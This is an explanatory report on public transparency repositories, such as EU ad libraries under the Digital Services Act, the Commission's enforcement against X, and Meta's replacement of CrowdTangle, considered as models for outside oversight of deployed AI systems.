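# Public transparency repositories as a model for external oversight of deployed AI systems

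## What is a transparency repository, and what is it for?

A transparency repository is a standing, searchable record of what a company's system did or carried, open to people outside the company. The best-known kind is the ad library, which holds the advertisements that a platform has shown. Other repositories have let researchers search a social network's public posts. Unlike a transparency report, in which a company publishes its own totals, a repository holds the individual entries, so a journalist who doubts a total can recount them. A repository also differs from an audit, which examines a company for a set purpose and then ends, because it stays open and people can use it for questions that nobody at the company foresaw.

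Online platforms have kept such records for advertisements and posts. It is less clear whether anyone could keep a useful one for AI systems, and the first problem is deciding what an entry would be.

### An advertisement and a conversation

*Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) lists what an ad-library entry must hold under EU rules: the ad itself, the advertiser, the payer if different, the dates, the targeting, and the number of people reached in each member state. Viewers appear only as totals. The advertiser wanted the public to see the ad, so publishing it again reveals little private information. Because the same ad is shown many times, one entry can cover a million viewings.

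A conversation with a chatbot has none of these properties. The user wrote half of it, probably expecting no one else to read it, and it may contain a diagnosis or a quarrel with an employer. Each conversation happens only once, so a million conversations would need a million entries, and someone who read one would learn little about the next. A reader may not even be able to tell from the text what was going on. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an unpaid payment. The user could be running a phishing scam, or could be owed money by an acquaintance and find the subject awkward.

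EU law already separates public from private material in roughly this way. The preamble to the *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which regulates online services, uses the phrase "dissemination to the public" only for information that a potentially unlimited number of people can reach. In January 2026, Rijo notes, the European Commission applied the law's strictest rules to WhatsApp's public Channels feature but not to its private messaging.

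### Why testing the model does not settle the matter

Outsiders often test the model instead of examining conversations, which avoids the privacy problem. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. These tests can show that a harm is possible, but not whether it is happening or how many people it affects.

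Nicholas gives two examples of the difference. Parents and teachers expected ChatGPT to cause a surge of cheating in schools, but the first research on the question found that high school students were cheating no more than before. In the second example, testers found that leading chatbots gave wrong answers about US elections, including directions to the wrong polling place, and shortly afterwards Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Whether that helped depends on how many people had been asking Gemini about elections and what they had been asking, which no one can learn by testing the model.

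Tests made before release are also weak because they rely on assumptions about what users will do, as *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out, and users then do other things. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that people change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs and find uses its makers never intended, and cites Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as an example.

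So an outsider needs some record of real use, which could conceivably cover deployments, agent actions or misuse enforcement instead of conversations. A record of deployments would list the AI systems in use, who runs each one and for what purpose. A record of agent actions would list individual acts, such as payments, by AI agents, which are systems that use tools to do things like run code or make purchases, as well as producing text. A record of misuse enforcement would show how an AI company responds to users who break its rules, whether it refuses, warns, suspends or reports them. All three are attractive because they could leave out most of what users typed, although a list of someone's purchases can be as revealing as a chat.

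### Four tasks and the data they need

What a record must contain depends on what somebody wants to do with it.

Finding a harmful case is the least demanding use of a repository. The record needs individual entries, a way to search them, and enough detail for a reader to recognise the harm. It need not be complete, since one real ad for a fake investment is a finding regardless of what other ads the platform carried. Even complaints from the public can serve. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how audits work in other industries, cites research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted their next inspection results, and reports to the US vaccine side-effect database predicted real safety problems. It also cites evidence that residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to city hotlines about the state of their streets. A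 record built on complaints will therefore turn up real cases but miss problems in places where people do not complain.

Measuring how common a harm is requires much more information. Two hundred harmful answers would be one in fifty across ten thousand conversations, but one in five million across a billion. An outsider therefore needs to know the total amount of use, which is the denominator, and the record's coverage, which is the share of the events it should include that it actually includes. If a record holds *n* harmful events, its coverage is *c* and the denominator is *N*, the true rate is *n*/(*cN*), so a record that includes half of the events makes the harm look half as common as it is. Often an outsider knows only *n*. A random sample of all use would avoid this problem, but a sample of volunteers would not. Nicholas says of schemes in which users donate their chat histories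 that the people with the interest and skill to take part may not resemble other users.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars as a case study for deployed AI in general. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. These reports are good for spotting failures, but they do not adjust for distance driven, so a company whose cars drive more will have more crashes to report. Severe outcomes are also so rare that showing a difference in them takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

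To test a company's claim, an outsider needs the claim to be specific enough that it could be proved false. Raji and colleagues suggest replacing "Is there bias?" with a question such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of US fair housing law. The outsider also needs the data behind the claim, or equally good data, and the conditions under which the company produced its result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about the leading AI companies rarely includes those conditions, and rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. The data must also cover more than one point in time. After Facebook said that it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing ads, it took repeated audits to show that the discrimination was continuing.

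Comparing companies is the hardest of the four, because it requires all of this from every company, on the same definitions and under similar conditions. California had companies report miles driven and "disengagements", times when a test car dropped out of self-driving mode. Even with miles as a denominator, the comparison fails. Lin and colleagues explain that the companies chose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and that the reports left out simulation and driving on private roads or in other states. In the federal crash data, several reports may describe one crash, and companies differ in how much they learn about their own crashes, so a company that watches its cars closely can look worse than one that does not.

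One study made a better comparison, between the crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis over 7.14 million miles and benchmarks for human drivers. It depended on mileage data that Waymo held and public databases lacked, and Waymo was involved in the work, so Lin and colleagues want independent replication where feasible. For chatbots, even the unit of comparison is uncertain. Miles are roughly comparable, but one "session" can be a quick question or an agent's day of work on somebody's accounts.

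### Who does the checking

An internal audit is carried out by a company's own staff, a commissioned audit by someone the company hires, and an independent audit by a party the company neither controls nor chooses. In the auditing trade's own terms, as Raji and colleagues set them out, a company makes a first-party audit of its own products, a customer or other contractual partner makes a second-party audit, and an "ostensibly independent" body makes a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may be indistinguishable in practice from a first-party audit when the company picks the auditor, pays the bill, and decides what the auditor may see.

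One example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. It commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of a single assessment and included no independent examination of the company's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Evidence from other industries mostly points the same way. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund instead of by the firm they inspected. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before. Internal audits still have value, as Raji and colleagues note, because the company usually has the fullest data. But the word "independent" needs checking each time it is used. The draft DSA,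 for example, applied it to commissioned audits, in which the audited company would choose and pay the auditor.

Depending on a developer for access can compromise an auditor's independence, just as depending on it for money can. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) grades evaluation projects by who controls the targets, the execution and the publication, and rates a project as only partly independent if it depends on infrastructure that somebody else can withdraw. Many outside assessments of AI would probably fall short of full independence by this standard. According to Brundage and colleagues, most rely on public information and public products, and when a developer does give assessors access to its files, it does so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

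They propose a profession of auditors with deep, confidential access, who would disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. They doubt that public records would be enough on their own, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. That argument seems right for model internals and security practices, but it is weaker against recording what deployed systems do, where much of the harm falls on people outside the company. Without such records, outsiders have often had to collect data themselves, at some legal risk. Raji and colleagues mention that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch over its research.

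### The Digital Services Act in outline

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most developed legal scheme for opening platforms to outsiders. It covers online intermediaries, from internet providers to marketplaces and social networks. The DSA's heaviest duties fall on very large platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A designated service has four months to comply. It must then assess its systemic risks every year (society-wide risks such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights), undergo audits, keep an ad library and give approved researchers access to data. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026, as a search engine. The Commission alone enforces the duties specific to very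 large services, while a national authority in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator, supervises smaller ones. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Digital Services Act* (2024) put the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover, with up to 1% for procedural breaches such as supplying misleading information, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for delay.

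### Whether disclosure changes anything

Critics of transparency doubt that records achieve much by themselves. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits of the transparency ideal, which assumes that observing a system lets people understand it, and that understanding it lets them govern it. Either step can fail. Exposure does not affect a company that is immune to shame, and the trade in personal data has so far continued despite calls for transparency. A company can also comply by releasing so much that nobody finds the important parts. And disclosure leaves oversight to members of the public, who lack the time to do it and the power to act on what they find.

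Studies of disclosure in other fields partly support the critics. Raji and colleagues review one study that found food businesses followed safety rules better once their inspection results had to be public, and others that found similar schemes ineffective. In one study, restaurant grading drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

Nicholas accepts much of the criticism but replies that it need not apply to data on AI use, because lawmakers were then writing AI rules, researchers had money to study the subject, and the data had a definite purpose. The first reason may not last, since legislatures can lose interest. A stronger version of the reply is that a record works when somebody has both the means to read it and the authority to compel a change. *Transparent to whom?*, also from 2018, supports the first of these conditions, concluding that nobody can hold algorithms accountable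 without a critical audience.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Meta can still contest the finding. In proceedings open since April 2024, the Commission found that millions of scam ads had been seen billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the danger in its own yearly risk assessments, but it stayed largely unchanged through the first four of them, which is about what Ananny and Crawford would predict. The Commission's power to fine Meta may now force a change. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation drew on "publicly available external evidence", Meta's answers and complaints passed on by national coordinators, though the announcement does not identify the external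 evidence or mention the ad library.

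## What have ad libraries let outsiders find, and what have they missed?

Ad libraries began as a way to protect elections. Under the EU's voluntary 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, Facebook and Google promised to open archives of political ads in time for the 2019 European Parliament elections.

The first ad libraries disappointed the people who had asked for them. Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024), a test of ad libraries run with the research company CheckFirst, reports that Facebook's early tool did not show whom advertisers had paid to reach or how people had responded. The tool also capped the number of searches, offered no bulk download and gave ads no unique identifier, so Mozilla could not work out how complete the library was. Google's tool had filters and bulk downloads, but it also left out data on targeting and engagement.

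Another weakness of political ad archives is that the company must decide which ads are political. If it misses one, the ad never enters the archive, and outsiders searching there will not learn that it ran. Platforms still used different definitions of a political ad when Mozilla ran its tests in the winter of 2023–24.

### What Article 39 requires

The Digital Services Act avoids that problem by covering every ad on a very large service, whatever its subject. Article 39 requires each entry to include the ad, the name of the product, service or brand, the subject matter, the advertiser, the payer, the dates, the reach and, for a targeted ad, the main criteria used to include or exclude people. The repository must also hold posts that users have declared to be commercial, such as paid endorsements by influencers.

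The company must keep an entry for as long as the ad runs and for one year after it last appears. Users must be able to search on several criteria at once. The company must also provide an application programming interface (API), which lets programs retrieve the data automatically, because thousands of ads are too many to study by hand.

The one-year rule applies even if the advertiser deletes the ad. The European Commission explains in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that dishonest advertisers could otherwise obstruct research by removing their ads. The decision fined the social network X for breaches that included a defective ad library.

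The one year that Article 39 requires is still short. European Parliament elections are five years apart, so a library that kept ads only that long would never hold two campaigns at once. In 2019, Mozilla and a group of outside experts asked for at least ten years. In early 2024, Meta's and Google's libraries went back six years, but Article 39 does not require them to keep the older ads.

Repositories also contain less information about ads that a platform has removed as illegal or against its terms, because Article 39 exempts some of the details. Those are probably the ads a fraud researcher would most want to read. Platforms have to include influencers' commercial posts only if the influencers declare them. Mozilla cites a check by the Commission and consumer authorities in which 97% of influencers posted commercial content but only 20% consistently disclosed it.

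Amazon challenged the duty in the EU courts, arguing that a public repository would expose business secrets. In September 2023 the President of the General Court temporarily exempted it. On 27 March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ended the exemption, putting the aims of the law ahead of Amazon's commercial interests. Amazon then opened an ad library with an API.

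The argument for secrecy is weak for some fields. The Commission later pointed out in the X case, citing the Amazon order, that EU law already required platforms to disclose on whose behalf an ad appears. The argument is stronger for targeting criteria and reach, since a competitor could learn from them how an advertiser builds a campaign. But without them, an outsider who could see what an ad claimed could not tell whom it was meant for.

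### What a missing search field rules out

An ad library's search fields determine which studies outsiders can do. Suppose a journalist wants to find out who is paying for ads that use a celebrity's face to sell a fake investment. The journalist can find the ads with a keyword search, but not in a library that can be searched only by advertiser name, because that name is what the journalist is trying to find.

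Google's library, which covers its search engine and YouTube, can be searched only by advertiser name or web domain. Mozilla complained in 2024 that the library still had no keyword search after six years. NetLab UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found the same limit in its 2026 comparison of 15 platforms. In Mozilla's test, searches of Snapchat's library required the publisher's exact name.

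X's library was stricter still. Every search required an advertiser, a single member state and a period, so users had to know in advance which advertiser to suspect. Following one advertiser across all 27 member states took 27 searches of 200 seconds each, or an hour and a half of waiting.

The Commission gives an example of what such limits keep researchers from finding. Before the European elections of June 2024, the research group AI Forensics analysed disinformation campaigns, probably of Russian origin, that ran as ads on Facebook and Instagram. An expert from CheckFirst told the Commission that equivalent research on X would need better search functions, possibly across several member states at once. Another company, Ravineo, wanted to compare politicians' ad campaigns on X but found the tool too slow and limited.

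Meta's library does accept keyword searches. To explain why ad libraries matter, Mozilla cites two investigations from 2023, both about Facebook. The campaign group Reset described networks of fake accounts that bought ads, and CheckFirst described scammers who impersonated news organisations and well-known creators. Researchers may find more deceptive advertising on Meta than on Google or X partly because they can search Meta's library by keyword, so these findings don't show that Meta carries more of it.

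Even a well-designed library shows only the ads that ran, not the ones the platform rejected, so someone who finds fifty scam ads cannot tell whether the platform's checks stopped fifty others or fifty million. This may be one reason the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) found that the DSA had not yet made it clearer how well large platforms' safeguards keep their advertising systems from harming users and society.

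### How many ads were missing

Mozilla and CheckFirst tested directly whether ad libraries were complete. Between December 2023 and January 2024, they captured 100 ads at random on each platform, waited 24 hours, and then searched the platform's library for the same ads by keyword or advertiser.

| Service | Ads found in the library |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 100% |
| Snapchat | 100% |
| X | 100% |
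| YouTube | 100% |
| AliExpress | 99% |
| Pinterest | 87% |
| Instagram | 83% |
| TikTok | 83% |
| Bing | about 75% |
| Google Search | 67% |
| Facebook | 65% |

The testers had trouble matching any of their Booking.com ads to an entry because so many entries looked alike. Apple's App Store had a similar problem, with several identical ads for one app.

Some of the lower scores may exaggerate the gaps. Google said that ads could take 48 to 72 hours to appear. It also assembles many search ads from interchangeable pieces of text, so an ad that a tester saw might not match any single entry. Mozilla checked only whether each ad was present, not whether its details were true. It found 99 of the 100 ads on AliExpress, but the targeting criteria for 65% of them were missing or lacked figures for each country.

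A high score did not make a library useful. Snapchat, X and YouTube all scored 100%, but none offered keyword search. Facebook's library had keyword search but was missing about a third of the ads. Mozilla concluded that no platform had a fully working repository and struggled to name the best one.

X's ad library, which had earned a perfect score, did worse in a longer test. Paul Bouchaud, of the Institut des Systèmes Complexes in Paris, started from 31,362 ads that X had shown to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. X's search tool was too limited to look up all of them, so Bouchaud took two samples. The library held 58% of 250 ads drawn at random. The other sample covered 20 of the 200 largest advertisers in France. One was missing from the library entirely, and Bouchaud found 5,768 of the 11,045 ads from the other 19, or 52%. Including the missing advertiser lowers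 the figure to 47%.

X objected that the sample was very limited. A random sample of 250 ads has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain a 42-point gap. However, the result applies only to the ads that these 151 people saw.

Mozilla found all the ads it looked for and Bouchaud little more than half, and the Commission suggests that the timing and size of the tests may explain the difference. Mozilla's team looked for its ads the day after they were shown. Bouchaud's ads covered more than seven months, and by the time of the search some advertisers had deleted their accounts or X had suspended them. The Commission also says that Mozilla's check on X covered only ten ads shown to one user, although Mozilla's report gives 100 per platform.

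The Commission also saw ads disappear in the same way. On 7 May 2024 it requested a report on a large advertiser in Germany, the game Hero Wars, and received more than 260 ads. On 13 June it repeated the request for the same period and received an empty report, although some of those ads were less than a year old.

A test made the day after an ad appears cannot detect entries that disappear later. Platforms suspend accounts that break their rules, so if an advertiser's entries vanish along with its account, the library will tend to lose the worst ads first.

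### Libraries in different countries

Mozilla tested what people in the EU could see. NetLab UFRJ compared the EU with Brazil and the UK, rating each platform in each place from 0 to 100. It rated 14 of the 15 platforms for advertising, leaving out Bluesky because it carries no ads.

Half of the 14 platforms offered little or no advertising data in the EU, the UK or Brazil. The others often provided much more data in Europe than in Brazil. NetLab put YouTube and TikTok in its second-highest band in the EU, but in Brazil YouTube was in the lowest band above zero and TikTok offered nothing. Meta's API covers every ad in the EU and the UK, but in Brazil it exports only ads labelled as political or about social issues. NetLab infers that the companies can provide the data and do so where regulators press them. That seems right, since Meta and TikTok had also extended some of their EU features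 to the UK, where no law required it.

Some ad libraries did not work properly despite legal pressure. In the EU, X's export function returned no data for any search NetLab tried, and Snapchat's library gave errors or empty results. Two years earlier, Mozilla had found every Snapchat ad it looked for, so a library can pass a test and later stop working.

The EU's rules on political advertising were meant to make it more transparent, but they also led to ordinary users having fewer ways to get data on ads. The rules require disclosures on political ads and limit how advertisers may target them. Meta and Google responded by refusing political ads in the EU. Google's library website had let visitors export data only on ads labelled political, so they were left with nothing to export. Meta's website also stopped offering exports of any kind of ad in the EU, which is one reason NetLab gave Meta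 a higher score in the UK. Both companies still provide data on other ads through their APIs.

### The case against X

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, sent it preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. According to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025), the fine was lower than expected, and the Commission did not base it on the revenue of Elon Musk's other businesses. The Commission addressed the decision to Musk personally and to X's holding companies because it treated them as one economic unit that he controls.

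One of the decision's three grounds is the Commission's finding that the design of the blue tick beside an account's name deceived users. Twitter had given the tick to accounts whose identity it had checked. X kept the symbol and the word "verified" but sold them to subscribers, who could be anonymous. In *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, Fabbri (2026) reports that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. Users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to learn what the tick now meant.

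#### The ad library

The Commission found search limits and missing ads in X's ad library, and also concluded that X had deliberately made users wait 200 seconds for a report. After a user requested a report, the web page checked X's server every two seconds to see whether it was ready, and released it only after exactly 100 checks. Reports with no ads took just as long. When the Commission's engineers sent the 100 checks in quick succession, the report arrived within seconds. X replied that it had not slowed the tool on purpose and that rebuilding it would be costly, which is hard to reconcile with the engineers' result.

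The reports linked to the original post instead of including the ad's content. Advertisers could alter or delete the post, and X's terms forbade users from copying it automatically before that happened. Influencers' paid posts were in a separate 13-gigabyte file, which was too large for ordinary software to open. It had at least 161 million lines, and each line appeared at least 57 times. A faulty link prevented anyone from downloading reports for at least ten days in October 2023.

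The API did not work either. It returned an error message that pointed to X's paid subscriptions, but an account with a $100-a-month subscription got the same error. X said it had fixed a bug in July 2024, but the Commission still could not access the API when it tried again in February 2025.

X's best argument was that it had no guidance on what the law required. Article 39 does not define "searchable" or "multicriteria queries", and the Commission had not issued the guidelines that the article allows. Mozilla had also asked for guidelines. X added that other platforms interpreted the law similarly. The Commission answered that one company's breach does not excuse another's, and that it had also opened cases against TikTok and AliExpress. It held that users must be able to search by all the ad information listed in Article 39, but it dropped its earlier view that this included influencers'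 posts. X's complaint about guidance therefore has some merit for search fields, but it does not excuse the API's failure or a delay that served no technical purpose.

X also argued that naming private individuals who pay for ads would invade their privacy. The Commission replied that Article 39, by design, protects the personal data of people who see ads but not that of advertisers. The President of the General Court had already rejected a similar argument from Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, reasoning that a name in an ad library does not necessarily reveal what the person does.

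X pointed to its external auditors, who had concluded that it complied with the duty to publish a repository. Yet in their report for 2024, the auditors called the search output "overly challenging for the average user". An outsider who relied on their conclusion would have learned nothing about the faults that Bouchaud, CheckFirst and the Commission's engineers found by using the library.

#### Researchers' access to public posts

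The third ground was that X had obstructed researchers. The DSA requires very large services to maintain an ad library and to give qualifying researchers access to publicly visible data, such as posts. A separate scheme lets vetted researchers apply for non-public data.

Twitter had let researchers retrieve posts through an API since 2006, and from 2021 it ran a programme for academics. The company closed the programme in spring 2023, a few months before the DSA's duties began to apply to it on 28 August. From then until November, researchers had to buy the same subscriptions as businesses. A basic subscription allowed 10,000 posts a month, on a network where people publish several hundred million a day. The next tier cost $5,000 a month, and the largest started at $42,000. X told the Commission that researchers could also have applied through a general email address, but it had never announced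 this, and none of the researchers the Commission interviewed knew of it.

By a conservative estimate, more than a hundred research projects, some of them EU-funded, stopped between April and November 2023. Researchers who regained access later could not fully make up the loss, because posts containing disinformation or hate speech often disappear within weeks.

X introduced an application form in November 2023, after the Commission asked about its arrangements. Researchers sent in 143 applications by the end of the year, and X approved none of them before 26 January 2024. By May 2024, according to Fabbri, it had rejected 95.8% of applications. It rejected many on the ground that the research would not "solely" concern systemic risks in the EU. The Commission listed twelve such projects that appeared to qualify and examined four in depth, along with X's internal reasons for refusing them.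 X also rejected applicants because they were based outside the EU, even when they were studying risks inside it. Three employees, working part-time, decided the applications.

Researchers whom X accepted could retrieve a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had allowed. X's terms still banned scraping, the automatic collection of data from web pages. Fabbri notes that researchers need to scrape to study how X's recommendation system chooses what people see, so the ban kept them dependent on whatever X's API supplied. NetLab UFRJ met the same resistance when it applied in October 2025. After several reminders, X refused without further explanation in December, the month of the fine.

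#### What has happened since the fine

The public could not read the decision for several weeks, until the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released a partly redacted copy on 28 January 2026 and presented it as proof of European censorship (Marsh and Seiling, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, 2026). The Commission did not publish the decision until May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). Fabbri argues that protecting business secrets is a poor reason to withhold it, because most of the evidence came from tests that researchers without inside information could in principle repeat. This is also an argument for public records, since outsiders had found many of the faults before the Commission confirmed them.

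TikTok settled a similar case, without a finding against it, by making binding commitments. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, TikTok's library will show each ad in full, as it appeared in users' feeds, with the web addresses it linked to, and TikTok will update the library more quickly.

X has now made promises as well, in an action plan that the Commission accepted in July 2026 and summarised in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X is to make its ad library faster, add more information to it and provide a working API. Users will be able to filter ads by content and targeting criteria and read the results on the page, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. Researchers who qualify will get free access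 and quicker decisions, and X's terms will no longer forbid them from scraping public data.

The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, advised in June that the plan was insufficient. It considered the changes partly adequate but objected to the arrangements for auditing them. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. The Board's concern about auditing looks reasonable, because X's earlier auditors had passed its ad library. X has until January 2027, more than three years after the duties took effect, to carry out the plan, and must then submit an external audit.

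X's owner is trying to have the fine overturned. The US government has announced that it will join the case on Musk's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

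## What was lost when Meta shut down CrowdTangle?

Meta shut down CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, the year after Twitter ended its free programme for academics. Tens of thousands of journalists, researchers and civil society groups had used the tool to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) blames both closures for a growing gap between the supply of independent evidence about social media and the demand for it.

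### What CrowdTangle did

CrowdTangle was a database of public posts, with counts of the likes, shares and comments on each. Users could search it by keyword, follow a list of accounts, or see how a page had grown. They could also export the data. For *Followers do not dictate the virality of news outlets on social media* (2024), researchers downloaded the entire history of each outlet's Facebook page as a table.

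CrowdTangle's record of Facebook was far from complete. According to *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), it covered more than six million pages and groups, including all those with at least 100,000 followers or members and some smaller ones that users had asked CrowdTangle to add. Researchers who monitor unreliable sources may have made many of those requests, so such sources could be over-represented. *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023) notes that CrowdTangle's browser extension listed at most 500 of the posts that shared a given link. CrowdTangle also didn't show how many people had seen a post. It was therefore good for finding harmful posts but poor for measuring how common they were on Facebook as a whole.

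Even so, journalists and researchers learned a lot from CrowdTangle. UTS's *Meta just closed a vital online research tool* reports that Australian Broadcasting Corporation journalists used it to monitor the growing influence of the QAnon conspiracy movement. The article was written by academics in Sydney who had used CrowdTangle to study how well Meta curbed vaccine misinformation. In 2020 Meta gave election boards in every US state access, to help them spot misinformation and attempts to suppress voting. Vera AI, a disinformation research project, used CrowdTangle data to detect accounts that shared links in a coordinated way, and sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day.

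### From purchase to closure

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded CrowdTangle in 2011, and media companies such as CNN and BuzzFeed became clients. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in 2016 and made it free. For several years the company promoted it by training academics and newsrooms and publicising their research, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool*.

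In 2020 the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose used CrowdTangle data to set up an automated Twitter account that listed each day the US Facebook pages whose links had drawn the most reactions. Right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino regularly led the list. The account embarrassed Facebook's executives, according to *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024), an investigation in the Columbia Journalism Review. The executives objected that reactions do not show how many people saw a post. The objection was fair, since a small, excitable audience can push a post up such a list, but only the company had the viewing figures needed to check. In 2021 Facebook began publishing its own reports on the most widely viewed posts, which suggested that spam was often more prevalent than political content. Researchers questioned how it had reached that conclusion.

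That same year Meta disbanded the CrowdTangle team and stopped admitting new users, according to Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, complained in *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* that reduced support had made the tool "regularly unusable". In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle that August, less than three months before the US presidential election. More than 170 people and organisations, including Silverman, signed a letter asking Meta to delay the closure until January 2025, but Meta closed it in August as planned.

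Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called CrowdTangle a "degrading tool", though Meta's own cuts had contributed to its decline. The company also said it was replacing CrowdTangle to meet the DSA's requirements on data access. Silverman thought the closure was probably part of Meta's wider retreat from news. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that embarrassment also played a part.

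### The replacement

Meta launched the Meta Content Library in August 2023 and described it in *New Features and Additional Transparency Measures* (2023) as the most comprehensive access of its kind. The Library has a searchable website and an API for larger analyses. Researchers must run those analyses in a "clean room", a locked computing environment from which they can export summary results but not the posts.

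The comparison below draws on CJR's findings, a late 2023 trial by the Canadian research group Social Media Lab, Meta's later documentation, and Bellingcat's guide for online investigators, *Meta Content Library*.

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Journalists, academics, officials and campaigners; no new users after 2021 | Staff of universities and of non-profit bodies with research as a main purpose or core activity |
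| Coverage | Mostly large public pages, groups and accounts | Public pages, groups and events; Facebook profiles that are verified or have at least 100 followers |
| Measures | Reactions, shares, comment counts, page growth | Also view counts and the text of comments |
| Search | By keyword and by custom list, with performance over time | By keyword, with filters; no tracking of a custom list's performance (2024) |
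| Volume | Bulk downloads | 500,000 posts a week (2023) |
| Export | Tables of posts, including a page's full history | Posts from larger or verified accounts only, such as pages with 15,000 fans |
| Analysis | In any software | Through the API, in Python or R inside the clean room |
| Links to the original posts | Yes | No (2024) |

CJR published its comparison jointly with Proof News, a non-profit news site. Proof News, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute found that the Library had fewer features than CrowdTangle on eleven key topics. The count doesn't measure how much each feature matters, and journalists, who stood to lose access, did much of the counting. But losing some of these features had practical effects. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, who worked on Vera AI and helped Roose with the Twitter account, said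 that the Library allowed neither the automatic exports to fact-checkers nor a daily public list like Roose's.

The clean room also made results harder to check. Social Media Lab's testers could not use Gephi, a common program for drawing networks, or show their data to a journal's reviewers. Meta deleted their working files after 30 days. A researcher who repeated the analysis later might get a different answer, because users had deleted posts or added reactions in the meantime. In its more recent assessment of Threads, Meta's text-based network, NetLab UFRJ still objects that the Library's restrictions prevent researchers from verifying results independently or working with other institutions.

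Most newsrooms could not get access to the Library because journalists had to work for a non-profit newsroom or with a research institution. Even the Bureau of Investigative Journalism was unsure whether it would qualify. Its reporters also objected that users may publish "research outputs" such as graphs and tables but not personal data, so a reporter who found someone inciting violence could not name that person. By the time CrowdTangle closed, Meta had reportedly admitted "several hundred" researchers to the Library.

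Applying could be slow for eligible researchers. API applicants needed an ethics board's approval, signatures from their institution and proof of technical skill. Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas at Austin said that some applications had stalled for a month or longer, and that this had damaged work on the US elections. In December 2025, Meta (2025) moved application reviews from the University of Michigan to CASD, a French centre for secure data access, and opened a new application portal that Meta runs itself.

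In May 2024, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which opposed the closure, asked CrowdTangle users how it would affect them. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports that 32 of the 36 respondents (89%) expected it to hinder their work. The respondents came from 34 organisations and were a tiny fraction of CrowdTangle's users. People with the most to lose were probably also more likely to answer, so the 89% can't be generalised to all users. Eleven respondents had applied for access to the Meta Content Library and four had received it, although some of the others may still have been waiting.

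### Did users get more data and better protection?

Meta defended the shutdown by saying that the Library covers more accounts than CrowdTangle and protects people's privacy better. The claim about coverage is largely true. Social Media Lab confirmed that the Library's coverage was much wider, and Meta has widened it since. In late 2023, the Library included an Instagram user's personal account only if it was public and had either 50,000 followers or a verified badge. Meta also responded to some complaints by promising, in *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (2023), to add comments and to let researchers download posts by widely known figures without entering the clean room.

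The Library's wider coverage is still incomplete, although Meta's documentation describes the API as a way to query its "full public content archive". Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how much of what an Instagram user sees is available to researchers. Between July and November 2024, they ran an automated account that browsed political posts and recorded everything Instagram recommended in its Explore feed, which shows public posts from strangers. From March to June 2025, they looked for the same posts in the Library and found about half. Instagram sent 236 pieces of data to the browser with a single post. The Library's API supplied 100 of them and its website 14.

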